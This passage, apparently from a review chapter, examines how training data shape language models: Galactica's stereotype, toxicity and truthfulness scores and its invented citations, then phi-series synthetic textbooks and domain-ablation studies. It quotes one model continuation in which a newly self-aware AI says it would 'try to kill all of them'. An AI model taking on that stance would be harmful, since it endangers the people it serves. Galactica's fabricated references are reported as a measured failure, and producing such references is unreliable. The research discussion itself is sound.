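The developers kept BIG-bench's question format out of pretraining and showed every model five examples before each task. This rules out the crudest kind of coaching, though general practice at answering questions could still have helped. The BIG-bench result shows that a mostly scientific corpus can support a fair amount of ordinary language skill, but not that it does so better than a general corpus, because a general model with the same task examples might have done better still.

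### Fewer stereotypes, little more truth

Practice at answering exam questions is a less likely explanation for how Galactica did on tests of prejudice. CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\log p(s_j^{\text{more}}) > \log p(s_j^{\text{less}})\right]$$

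Here *N* is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. A model with no preference scores 50. Galactica scored 60.5, GPT-3 67.2 and OPT 69.5, so Galactica was a little over half as far from 50 as OPT. On gender and nationality it came within two points of 50. But on age it scored 69.0, worse than both other models, and on sexual orientation it scored 77.4, between GPT-3's 76.2 and OPT's 78.6.

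A model that is bad at everyday sentences could also score close to 50, because it would choose more or less at random. A second test, StereoSet, helps to rule this out because it adds an unrelated sentence to each set. Galactica chose a sensible sentence over an unrelated one about as often as OPT did, scoring 75.0 to OPT's 74.8, but it chose stereotypes less often, 56.2% of the time to OPT's 59.9%. Taylor and colleagues attribute the difference to Reddit, a main source of OPT's training data, where stereotypes are likely to be more common than in journals. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by retraining OPT without Reddit.

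Galactica also produced less toxic text in a test called RealToxicityPrompts. The developers had each model continue 5,000 sentence openings, some of them already offensive, 25 times each. An automatic classifier then estimated how likely each continuation was to be toxic. Galactica's average was well below those of the other models, even after the most offensive openings. The continuations were only 20 tokens long, so the test doesn't measure how a model behaves in a long conversation.

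The result on TruthfulQA was much weaker. Galactica chose the true answer to 26% of the test's 817 questions, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM. Questions usually have four or five options, so guessing would score somewhere over 20%, and Galactica was barely better than chance. Its three smallest versions all scored 19%.

The largest Galactica model got about three in four questions wrong on this test, even though only 1% of its training corpus was web pages. This counts against the idea that a clean corpus, such as one built from journals, makes a model truthful by exposing it to far fewer of the misconceptions found on the web. Taylor and colleagues concluded that training data alone doesn't explain why language models do poorly on the test.

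One reason may be that the filter removed corrections along with errors, since journals seldom refute popular myths. A model trained on neither a myth nor its refutation can use little except the question's wording, and TruthfulQA's questions are worded to make the myth sound right. Many of them also concern law and finance, which the developers had largely filtered out. A broader collection of reliable text might therefore have helped more. But even with better sources, pretraining rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not it is true.

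### Three days in public

Meta put a demo of Galactica online on 15 November 2022, according to Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) reports that Meta withdrew it on 17 November, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, after an outcry over output that sounded plausible but was false. The blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022) reproduces a statement in which Meta said that it had paused the demo and that researchers could still obtain the models. Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the reaction, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*.

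Ross Taylor, the Galactica paper's first author, later gave an account of the release, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. Taylor wrote that the team had only eight people, was overstretched, and released a base model without checks. The team had put four disclaimers about hallucination on the demo and hoped to collect scientists' questions for use in post-training, but journalists asked about things outside the model's field. Taylor acknowledged that the team "should have known better."

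Taylor's point about journalists has some support. In *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*, de Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2023) had nine models write 75 texts each and checked them by hand. Galactica made factual errors in 73.3% of its texts, the highest rate of any model. The average was 46.4%, and OPT's rate was 48.0%. Galactica's errors were considerably more common when the prompt was the opening of a blog post, such as one about growing up in the Dutch city of Leeuwarden, than when it was the opening of a scientific paper. However, the researchers also counted any claim they couldn't verify in trusted sources as an error, which is a strict standard for blog posts about personal memories.

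But Galactica also invented things within its own field, and its developers had measured how often. In an experiment with a version of 6.7 billion parameters, Taylor and colleagues asked for the paper that introduced each of 1,705 methods, nearly all from machine learning. They then sorted the results by how often other papers cited the right answer. Some of their results, in percent:

| Citations of the correct paper | Correct | Invented | Wrong paper |
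|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 54.5 | 31.7 |
| 10 to 24 | 43.0 | 15.8 | 41.2 |
| 100 to 499 | 64.6 | 8.3 | 27.1 |
| 500 or more | 78.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |

The corpus contains an enormous number of citations, all in the same form, so the model learns to produce a convincing title followed by a surname. But if only one other paper cites a work, the model has just one example from which to learn that work's title. When it hasn't learned the title, it invents a reference in the usual form. The developers also trained a version that identified papers by code numbers instead of titles. For papers with a single citation, this version invented a reference only 3.5% of the time, but it was right only 1.8% of the time. The developers chose titles, which gave more correct answers but also more invented references.

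The larger model released to the public was more accurate. It named the right paper for 51.9% of machine-learning methods and datasets, compared with 30.9% for a conventional search system. But a search system can only return papers that exist, while Galactica could produce references, equations and technical terms whether or not it had the facts. Readers usually take these as signs that the writer has done the work, so fabrication is arguably worse in a science model than in a general one. In *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, the writer admired the research but saw a risk of large-scale fakery, and would have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo went online.

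### Other models trained from scratch on papers

SciBERT and PubMedBERT were trained on papers alone before Galactica, but they had well under a billion parameters, and their design suits them to labelling text rather than writing it. Taylor and colleagues note that ScholarBERT, another such model from 2022, had a corpus of more than 200 billion tokens, about twice the size of Galactica's. But ScholarBERT had only 770 million parameters, less than 1% as many as Galactica.

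A clean test of the corpus would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens with the same task examples, and vary only the rest of the text. Taylor and colleagues did not run such a test. In 2022, Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory came somewhat closer. In *Foundation Models of Scientific Knowledge for Chemistry*, they trained 28 models similar in design to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and compared most of them with GPT-2 itself. GPT-2 had been trained on 40 gigabytes of general web pages. The chemistry corpus held 670 gigabytes of papers and abstracts, or about 200 billion tokens, though no model was trained on all of it.

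The table below compares the model with the longest training run to the largest GPT-2, both with roughly 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy is the fraction of questions answered correctly. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test | Chemistry model | GPT-2 |
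|---|---|---|
| SciQ, science exam questions (accuracy) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| ARC-Easy, school science (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research (accuracy) | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks (accuracy) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Biomedical abstracts (perplexity) | 23.0 | 42.3 |
| WikiText, Wikipedia articles (perplexity) | 33.1 | 20.4 |
| LAMBADA, last words of passages from novels (perplexity) | 30.4 | 10.6 |

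The chemistry model predicted biomedical abstracts far better than GPT-2 did, yet it answered science questions no better. Galactica similarly wrote fluent scientific prose but invented references. The chemistry model was also clearly weaker than GPT-2 in general ability. On PIQA, where each question has two choices and guessing scores 0.50, it beat guessing by only half as much as GPT-2 did.

Horawalavithana and colleagues report that at least one of their models beat GPT-2 on each of two sets of chemistry exam questions. The evidence is weak because the college set has only 100 questions with four options each, so a model that guesses will often score 0.04 above or below the expected 0.25. The best of their models reached 0.36, but the model in the table scored 0.25.

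More training on papers improved some weak results much more than others. Training a model of the same size on four times as many tokens cut perplexity on LAMBADA from 71.4 to less than half that, but raised accuracy on PIQA only from 0.59 to 0.60. Papers contain enough ordinary English for a model to keep improving at it, but they seldom explain the everyday physical tasks that PIQA tests.

The kind of scientific text mattered too. A model trained only on abstracts scored 0.83 on SciQ, compared with 0.79 for one trained only on full papers, and was much better at predicting biomedical abstracts. The full-text model did better on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel, with a perplexity of 72.5 compared with 251. Abstracts are dense with science, while full papers contain more of the connecting prose that science shares with other writing.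 Models trained only on the Web of Science, a smaller collection of abstracts, were essentially unable to predict the LAMBADA endings, with perplexities above 140,000.

Horawalavithana and colleagues also continued training a finished GPT-2 model on their papers, and they report that models trained from scratch did better on scientific tasks. The comparison is doubtful evidence for starting with science alone, because something probably went wrong with the extra training. It made the medium-sized GPT-2 model worse even at science. Accuracy on SciQ fell from 0.77 to 0.61, and perplexity on biomedical abstracts rose from 61 to 88, although training on scientific papers should make a model better at predicting scientific abstracts. Minerva also started from a general model, but its score on MATH nearly quadrupled after further training.

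## Can machine-written textbooks replace the web?

Galactica's corpus held little text that explains basic ideas. Developers can fill such a gap by having a language model write the explanations. Microsoft tried this in 2023 with phi-1 and phi-1.5, two small models whose training data included machine-written textbooks. If developers can generate as much clear text as they want on any subject, they might not need web text at all.

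### From a topic to a chapter with exercises

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1 to write short Python programs. They considered public code poor training material, because many files make sense only alongside other files and many do little except set parameters. They had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 samples for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades, and used it to pick about 6 billion tokens from a collection of 35 billion. They then used GPT-3.5 to write less than 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. One textbook passage explains that a matrix is singular if its determinant is zero, gives a short function that checks for this, and applies it to an example.

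The hard part was getting varied text, because a language model tends to produce its most probable continuations, so repeated requests for a textbook produce nearly the same one. The solution is to change something in every request. TinyStories, an earlier project, had asked for short stories that each used a few randomly chosen words. Gunasekar and colleagues varied the topic and intended reader of the textbooks, and the function names in the exercises.

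Li, Bubeck and colleagues extended the recipe to general knowledge and common sense for phi-1.5 (*Textbooks Are All You Need II*, 2023). They chose 20,000 topics in areas such as science, daily activities and theory of mind (the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and feelings). They added samples of web text to the prompts for variety and generated about 20 billion tokens of new text.

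Microsoft kept some details of its method secret, but a team at Meta has published prompts for a similar procedure. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a model read a web page and outlined a ten-chapter textbook on its subject, aimed at schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then wrote the chapters one at a time from the outline, with exercises and answers. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens, so a whole book was about as long as a magazine article. One web page led to an outline for "The Baltimore Orioles' Spring Training", with a chapter on injuries and a glossary of baseball terms. A textbook corpus isn't limited to science unless its developers restrict the topics, and neither Microsoft nor Meta did so.

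The exercises mattered more than the textbooks for phi-1's best-known result, its score on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes Python functions from descriptions. A version of phi-1 with 350 million parameters scored 12.2% after training on unfiltered code. Filtering the code raised the score to 17.7%, adding textbooks raised it to 20.1%, and further training on the exercises raised it to 45%. The exercises have the same form as the test. Gunasekar and colleagues checked them for problems like those in HumanEval, but practice with a format can raise a score by itself, as it may have for Galactica.

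### Three corpora at the same model size

Li, Bubeck and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that Galactica lacked, training three models with the same design and 1.3 billion parameters on different data. Phi-1.5 learned from synthetic text and filtered code, the second model from filtered web pages and code, and the third from both collections. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so guessing scores 0.5.

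| Test | Synthetic text and filtered code | Filtered web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 0.734 | 0.604 | 0.740 |
| HellaSwag | 0.476 | 0.478 | 0.484 |
| PIQA | 0.766 | 0.743 | 0.770 |
| MMLU | 0.376 | 0.309 | 0.379 |
| HumanEval | 34.1% | 17.2% | 41.4% |

On WinoGrande, phi-1.5's margin over random guessing was more than twice the web-only model's. It also solved twice as many programming problems as the web-only model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, phi-1.5 scored 40.2% by writing short programs, while the web-only model scored below 3%. But the three models scored about the same on HellaSwag.

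The chemistry model that Horawalavithana and colleagues trained on papers did badly on PIQA, which tests common sense about everyday physical tasks, but phi-1.5 did slightly better on it than its web-only counterpart. The topics of phi-1.5's machine-written training text included daily activities. A corpus without web pages can therefore teach common sense if someone has a model write text about it.

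The amounts of data differ, which makes the table harder to read. Phi-1.5 had 30 billion tokens of data and trained for 150 billion. The combined model had 100 billion and trained for 300 billion. The web-only model drew on 95 billion tokens, but the developers' table of training costs leaves it out. Their mixture weights help to sort out the first two:

$$0.80 \times 150 = 120 \qquad\qquad 0.40 \times 300 = 120$$

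So both models trained on about 120 billion tokens of the new synthetic text. The combined model also trained on about 120 billion tokens of web text and 60 billion tokens from phi-1's code collection, while phi-1.5 used 30 billion from that collection. The combined model's better HumanEval score may come from the extra code. On the four other tests in the table, the extra web text and code together raised accuracy by less than 0.01.

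Filtered web pages added very little to a synthetic corpus at this size and on these tests. But the tests consist mostly of short questions with definite answers, like the exercises at the end of a textbook chapter. Li, Bubeck and colleagues suspect that such exercises taught phi-1.5 to follow simple instructions. They don't compare the three models on recall of obscure facts, where the web's range should help most.

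### Offensive prompts and a self-aware AI

The developers also hoped that a model without web data would produce less toxic text. They wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke bad answers and graded the responses by hand. Phi-1.5 passed 47 and failed 34. Meta's Llama2-7B failed 54, and Falcon-7B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, failed 50. Both passed fewer than 20.

This is a real difference, but phi-1.5 still failed 40% of the time. The other models were also about five times larger and were built by other teams. The web-only model would have made a better comparison, especially since most of its pages came from the web collection used to train Falcon.

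The best-known example is a prompt that begins a story about an AI that has just become self-aware after years of taking orders from humans. The prompt stops where the AI is about to say what it would do first. Falcon-7B wrote that the AI would "try to kill all of them". Phi-1.5 wrote that the AI would try to understand the motives behind its orders, and then gave a lesson on theory of mind. Li, Bubeck and colleagues attribute the first answer to science-fiction clichés from the web and the second to textbook material.

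This is one prompt, chosen to make a point. Llama2-7B was also trained on web text, and its continuation was harmless, with the AI trying to find out what it was. Testing the explanation requires controlled experiments that vary only the text about AI, which other researchers have since run. Phi-1.5's answer isn't obviously reassuring either. The AI in its continuation says it would predict what people think and feel and act on those predictions, and Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep that kind of knowledge out of a system.

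### What the generating model passes on

"No web data" describes only the last step in making a machine-written corpus, because the model that wrote the text had learned from a broad corpus. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3.5's training corpus, but GPT-3's was mostly web text. The prompts used to generate phi-1.5's training data also included samples of web text.

Information theory sets a limit on what this process can add. Let *F* stand for the facts about the world, *G* for the generating model, *S* for the seed text in its prompts and *T* for the text it writes. If *T* depends on the world only through *G* and *S*, then

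$$I(F; T) \leq I(F; G, S)$$

where *I* is mutual information. The new textbooks can't contain more about the world than the generator and its seeds already do. If neither holds the boiling point of some compound, the generator can only guess it, and the student model will learn the guess.

The process can also lose information. Kang and colleagues generated text at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results to sum to one. If the generator gives one wording a probability of 90% and another 10%, this setting changes them to about 96% and 4%. A second setting keeps only the most probable options that together reach 95%, so the rarer wording never appears. Across a corpus, unusual phrasings, opinions and facts become scarcer. When this loss repeats over several generations of models, it is part of what researchers call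 model collapse. Kang and colleagues found that their synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text.

A student model may also pick up its generator's manner and values. GPT-3.5 had already been post-trained, which discourages violent and abusive output. Phi-1.5's better record on offensive prompts might therefore come from imitating GPT-3.5's output rather than from the textbook style or the absence of web pages. Kang and colleagues also warn that synthetic text can carry over and amplify a generator's biases, but they didn't examine such biases.

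A student model can still surpass its teacher at reasoning. If the teacher solves a problem correctly 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer from five attempts is right 68% of the time, so a corpus of majority answers is more reliable than the teacher's usual output. For generated programs, running the code is an even better check. Voting doesn't help with facts the teacher never learned.

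### Phi-4 and the cost in factual recall

Microsoft used both kinds of check for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text in 50 types, including exercises and discussions. The researchers took seed passages from web pages, books and code, and collected questions from forums. They had a model answer each question several times, then discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed and as too hard or ambiguous if the answers were completely inconsistent. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, which they call its teacher, on graduate-level science questions (56.1 to 50.6) and on the MATH benchmark (80.4 to 74.6).

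They give two reasons why machine-written text might teach better than its sources. First, a person may work out a solution elsewhere and then write the final answer at the top, so a model has to predict the answer before seeing any steps. A language model writes from left to right, so its solutions put the steps first. Second, if a fact appears only in forum posts, a model may associate it with forum posts and fail to produce it in a chat. Rewriting the fact in the style of an assistant's answer makes it easier for the model to retrieve.

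Their experiments initially favored synthetic text even more strongly than the phi-1.5 experiments did. In one, they gave partly trained models the same amount of further training. Each model went through a fixed set of synthetic text either 4 or 12 times, and fresh web pages made up the rest of its training. The models with 12 repetitions scored higher on MMLU, although they saw less new text.

Abdin and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model of similar size trained on both web and synthetic data. The new model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, 4.9 higher on MATH and 0.8 higher on MMLU, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Synthetic-only models also hallucinated more. The synthetic data had improved since phi-3, so the gains don't isolate the effect of removing web pages.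 The loss on TriviaQA is more striking because it occurred despite that improvement.

When direct rewrites of web pages made up half of the training text, the drop in the TriviaQA score was smaller, at 7.7 points. This is probably because a rewrite keeps the facts on the page, while a freely written textbook contains only what the generator retained from its own training and what its prompt mentions.

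To choose phi-4's final mixture, the developers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. They held code and acquired sources, such as books and academic papers, at 25% of the data and varied the rest. A mixture heavy in synthetic text averaged 0.8 points above the final one but scored 3.0 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. A mixture of synthetic text and web pages had the same average as the final one and scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA, the only one of their eight tests on which web data clearly helped. They settled on 40% synthetic text, 15% web pages, 15% web rewrites, 20% code and 10% acquired sources, accepting a slightly lower average to preserve factual knowledge. Over 10 trillion tokens of training, phi-4 went through its synthetic text almost 14 times and its web pages just over once.

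Phi-4's low score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, reflects more than its training corpus. It scored 3.0, compared with 7.6 for phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Graphcore Research's *Phi-4 Technical Report*, a summary of the original, notes that post-training taught phi-4 to refuse many questions it would have answered wrongly. The base model's TriviaQA score was within 1.5 points of phi-3's.

### Larger comparisons with web text

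Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, to see how these effects change with scale. They compared unfiltered Common Crawl pages with three kinds of synthetic text: their ten-chapter textbooks, web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, and web pages rewritten as questions and answers. For models with 1 billion parameters they fitted the formula

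$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *L* is the loss on new text, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *B*, *β* and *E* are constants fitted separately for each mixture. The first term shrinks as training gets longer, and *E* is the loss that no amount of extra data would remove.

Training only on textbooks gave a clearly higher loss than training only on web pages. Mixing the two worked better, and a corpus of one-third textbooks and two-thirds web text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. The reverse proportions never did. Training only on rewritten web pages was no better than training on the originals, but in long runs a mixture with one-third rewritten text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone.

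These results seem to contradict phi-1.5's success without web pages. The choice of measure explains part of the difference. Kang and colleagues computed the loss over 15 collections of human writing, including film subtitles, novels and legal documents, and a model trained only on textbooks will predict subtitles badly however well it answers questions. Their generator also had only 7 billion parameters, and they took subjects from random web pages, whereas Microsoft chose its topics carefully. A larger generator might not have helped, though. In a separate experiment on rewritten pages, text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion.

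When the researchers fitted a formula that also included model size, the formula had a lower *E* for pure textbooks than for web text. Taken literally, this means textbooks would do better than web text with unlimited model size and data, but that is far beyond the scale of anything they trained.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests the same question with benchmarks instead of loss. It compares the average scores on 12 tests of models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 21 billion tokens. Training on Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks and blog posts, led to a score of 10.33, compared with 13.77 for the filtered web text from DataComp-LM. The poor result for textbooks is therefore not just an effect of measuring loss on subtitles and novels.

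The researchers also had a small model rewrite web pages in four teaching formats, and trained on each format with and without ordinary web text:

| Format | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of common questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mathematics problems alone beat the filtered web text, and adding web pages to them changed the score by no more than the usual variation between runs. The other three formats needed the web pages to beat the filtered web text's score of 13.77. The web pages mostly restored performance on WinoGrande, PIQA and HellaSwag. Some of the synthetic formats' advantage comes from their similarity to the tests, a concern Niklaus and colleagues raise themselves. In one comparison, the table format raised the score on a reading-comprehension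 test by 18.72 points but lowered the HellaSwag score.

They also found that tidy output can make worse training data. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics documents, the generator Qwen 3 followed the format perfectly, while only 68% of the documents from another generator, SmolLM2, had complete solutions. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text did better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 documents began with "Problem:", while SmolLM2's began in 1,897 different ways. Gunasekar and colleagues had worried about such repetition when they designed phi-1's prompts.

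*Recycling the Web* (2025) reaches the same main conclusion. Models trained only on rewritten text did worse than models trained on the best original pages, and mixtures did better than either. At 7 billion parameters, adding rewritten text to filtered web pages raised the average score by 2.3 points. Synthetic text can replace web text where the web offers little useful material. In *BhashaKritika* (2025), researchers continued training a small Llama model on a mixture with 30% text in Indian languages, and found that synthetic text could effectively replace web text in that portion. But the other 70% was still ordinary web, mathematics and code data, and the model had already had broad pretraining.

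### Does it help to write whole books?

Later chapters of a textbook build on what earlier chapters taught. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order matters to a language model. Working with Tencent and Peking University, they built a pipeline that starts with a list of 15,387 subjects. For each subject, a language model writes 10 to 15 statements, and a search finds related passages in an existing pretraining corpus. Software groups the passages by theme. A model then plans a table of contents, and another writes each section from about ten of the passages. For one basic kind of neural network, the search found 1,346 documents, which the pipeline turned into 45 books for different readers and in different styles. The full collection has 686,000 books and 32 billion tokens. A typical book is 44,000 tokens long, nearly nine times the length of one of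 Meta's.

The team used the books in midtraining, in a mixture of 200 billion tokens of which books made up 8%. They changed only that 8% and averaged the results of 28 tests:

| Book portion of the mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Complete synthetic books | 55.90 |
| The same text, with every section a separate document | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books joined together | 54.89 |
| Retrieved documents rewritten one at a time | 54.73 |
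| The original, natural books | 54.81 |

The second row is the most informative because it compares complete books with the same text split into sections. During this training, the model could look back only within the current document. It could therefore use a definition from an earlier section to predict text in a later one only when the book was kept whole. The third row shows that length alone doesn't explain the gain, since joining unrelated sections into long documents didn't help.

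Complete books also came first when the researchers repeated three of the conditions with Llama3-8B, scoring 40.96 against 40.10 for joined sections and 39.45 for natural books. They trained each model only once, so they can't say how much of a one-point difference would remain if they trained the models again. Compared with natural books, complete books raised the GSM8K score by 5.5 points but slightly lowered the MMLU and HellaSwag scores.

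Tao and colleagues replaced only the books in their training mixture and kept the web pages. Their pipeline also needed an existing corpus in which to find source passages. The pipeline would be easy to restrict to science, because 10,440 of its subjects lie outside the humanities and social sciences. If the books are spread evenly over the subjects, that would leave about 22 billion tokens, or a fifth the size of Galactica's corpus.

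## What knowledge and skill are lost without general text?

Galactica and phi-1.5 differed from their rivals in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell from their scores what any one kind of text contributes. Researchers can test this more directly with an ablation, in which they remove one kind of text from a corpus, train a new model on the rest and measure the difference. Others have looked for the mixture of web pages that most improves scores on a given test, or studied models whose corpora lack everyday text because of a filter or a licensing rule.

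### Removing one domain at a time

Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile, a public corpus that the research group EleutherAI assembled from 22 sources, into nine domains. These include Common Crawl, OpenWeb (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted), PubMed (biomedical papers), and an "academic" domain that consists largely of arXiv preprints. The team trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole Pile and nine more, each on the Pile with a different domain removed.

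They then gave every model the same extra training on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, and tested each one on 27 question-answering sets. Practice with the format may explain Galactica's lead over OPT, but it can't explain differences between these ten models, because they all had the same practice. The table shows how scores changed relative to the model trained on everything, for seven of the nine removals.

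| Domain removed | Share of data removed | All tests | Academic | Biomedical | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −5.9 | −4.6 | −8.0 |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −1.6 | 0.0 | −6.5 |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −5.8 |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2 | −1.5 | −5.8 | −5.9 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −4.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −5.8 |
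| Academic | 13% | +0.2 | +2.2 | −0.9 | −1.1 |

Removing Common Crawl's web text hurt performance the most on average. It seems strange that this also lowered scores on academic questions by 5.9, while removing academic papers raised them by 2.2.

Most of this is due to the tests, whose "academic" category includes elementary-school science, questions from school textbooks and reading exams. A preprint on quantum field theory doesn't explain why the moon has phases, but many web pages do. Longpre and colleagues say that the questions require no more scientific rigour than Wikipedia and the web can supply. They also suggest that large, varied domains cover enough subjects to provide plenty of academic information even when the academic domain is removed. Galactica had a similar gap because its corpus of papers contained little school-level explanation.

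Specialist text did matter for specialist questions. Without PubMed, biomedical scores fell by 5.8. Three of the four question sets in that category also belong to the academic category, which fell by only 1.5, so most of the loss probably came from the fourth set, BioASQ, which is about biomedical research. A fair test of what models learn from arXiv papers would need similarly advanced questions in physics and mathematics, but these 27 sets contain hardly any.

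### Size, chance and overlap

The removed domains differ greatly in size, so a larger drop doesn't mean that a domain's text is better, token for token. A crude correction is to divide each average change by the percentage of data removed. For Common Crawl, OpenWeb and PubMed this gives

$$\frac{-4.8}{27} \approx -0.18 \qquad \frac{-1.4}{7} = -0.20 \qquad \frac{-1.2}{15} = -0.08$$

By this measure, the two kinds of web text were about equally useful, and more than twice as useful as biomedical papers. Academic papers scored close to zero. Books scored highest, at −0.39, but the paper's list of file sizes implies that their share of the data was about twice what the table gives. With that larger share, books would score about the same as web text. The correction also assumes that the damage grows in proportion to the amount removed, which nobody tested.

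The model without Common Crawl had 27% less text to learn from, but every model trained for the same number of steps, or about 185 billion tokens. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues put the Pile at about 300 billion tokens. Without Common Crawl it would still hold about 219 billion, enough for the whole run without repeating any text. Longpre and colleagues removed near-duplicates first, so the real figure is lower, but a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

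What changed much more was the mixture. If *h*<sub>r</sub> is the weight of the removed domain, the weight of every other domain *i* rises to

$$h_i' = \frac{h_i}{1 - h_r}$$

Removing Common Crawl increases each remaining domain's share by a factor of 1.37 (1 / 0.73), so PubMed goes from 15% of the corpus to about 20%. Removing Wikipedia increases the other shares by only 2%. The Common Crawl experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing web pages with more papers, code, court opinions and books. It is more relevant to a science-only corpus than the Wikipedia experiment, because a developer who drops web pages would also replace them with other text.

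Chance is a bigger problem. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so how much scores vary between identical runs is unknown. Some results suggest that the variation is large. Removing Wikipedia raised scores by 7.2 on a group of three tests with slightly altered questions, even though two of the three are based on Wikipedia passages. Removing books raised the score on the one test about books by 1.0. Neither result has an obvious explanation. The gain of 2.2 on academic questions when academic papers were removed could easily be chance too.

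The common-sense column needs particular care, because every one of the nine removals lowered it. Biomedical papers seem an unlikely source of everyday common sense, yet removing them cost 5.9, about as much as removing OpenWeb. One possibility is that the model trained on the whole Pile happened to do well on these tests. Because all nine models are compared with that single run, a lucky score there would make every removal look harmful. Comparing the removals with each other avoids the problem. If *S*<sub>a</sub> and *S*<sub>b</sub> are the scores without domains *a* and *b*, then

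$$(S_a - S_{\text{full}}) - (S_b - S_{\text{full}}) = S_a - S_b$$

and the shared baseline drops out. On common sense, the model without Common Crawl was only 2.1 below the one without PubMed. On academic questions, it was 4.3 below the next-worst of the nine models. The damage to academic questions is thus better supported than the damage to common sense, which is the reverse of what the raw figures suggest.

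A science-only model's performance can't be predicted from the table, even if every measurement in it were perfect, because sources can overlap. If Common Crawl and OpenWeb both explain how to unblock a sink, the explanation is lost only when both are removed. A science-only corpus leaves out the web, books, news and conversation together, so the total loss could be considerably larger than the sum of the separate losses. Longpre and colleagues advise developers to include as many sources as possible, even ones that seem irrelevant to the intended use, and to put future effort into collecting books and varied web pages.

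### Sorting web pages by topic and format

Common Crawl contains recipes, football reports, shop listings and lecture notes, and the ablation can't show which of them the model needed. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as "Health" or "Travel", and also into 24 formats, such as "Tutorial" or "News Article". A page that explains how to make soup has the topic "Food & Dining" and the format "Tutorial".

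The corpus was 200 billion tokens of web text with junk and duplicates removed. A language model with 405 billion parameters labelled a sample of pages, and small classifiers trained on its labels then sorted the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was confident, the small classifier chose the same topic 93.5% of the time.

To find out which topics help with which tests, Wettig and colleagues used small runs to predict good mixtures, much as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. They trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture of topics. They then searched for the mixtures with the lowest predicted loss on the correct answers to practice questions from MMLU, HellaSwag, or both. They capped each topic at 6.5 times its natural share to avoid repeating pages. Finally, they trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of these mixtures.

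The best mixtures for the two tests were very different. These are some of the topics, as percentages of the training text:

| Topic | Web corpus | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
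| Social Life | 4.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |

The MMLU mixture also contained extra history, and the HellaSwag mixture extra pages on fashion and beauty. When the researchers repeated the search with formats, academic writing rose from 2.7% to 16.8% for MMLU, and tutorials rose from 3.6% to 20.2% for HellaSwag.

Science makes up 26.3% of the MMLU mixture, which is 6.4 times its natural share and almost exactly the limit set for the search. A higher limit might have led to a mixture with even more science, so 26.3% is not an estimate of the ideal amount.

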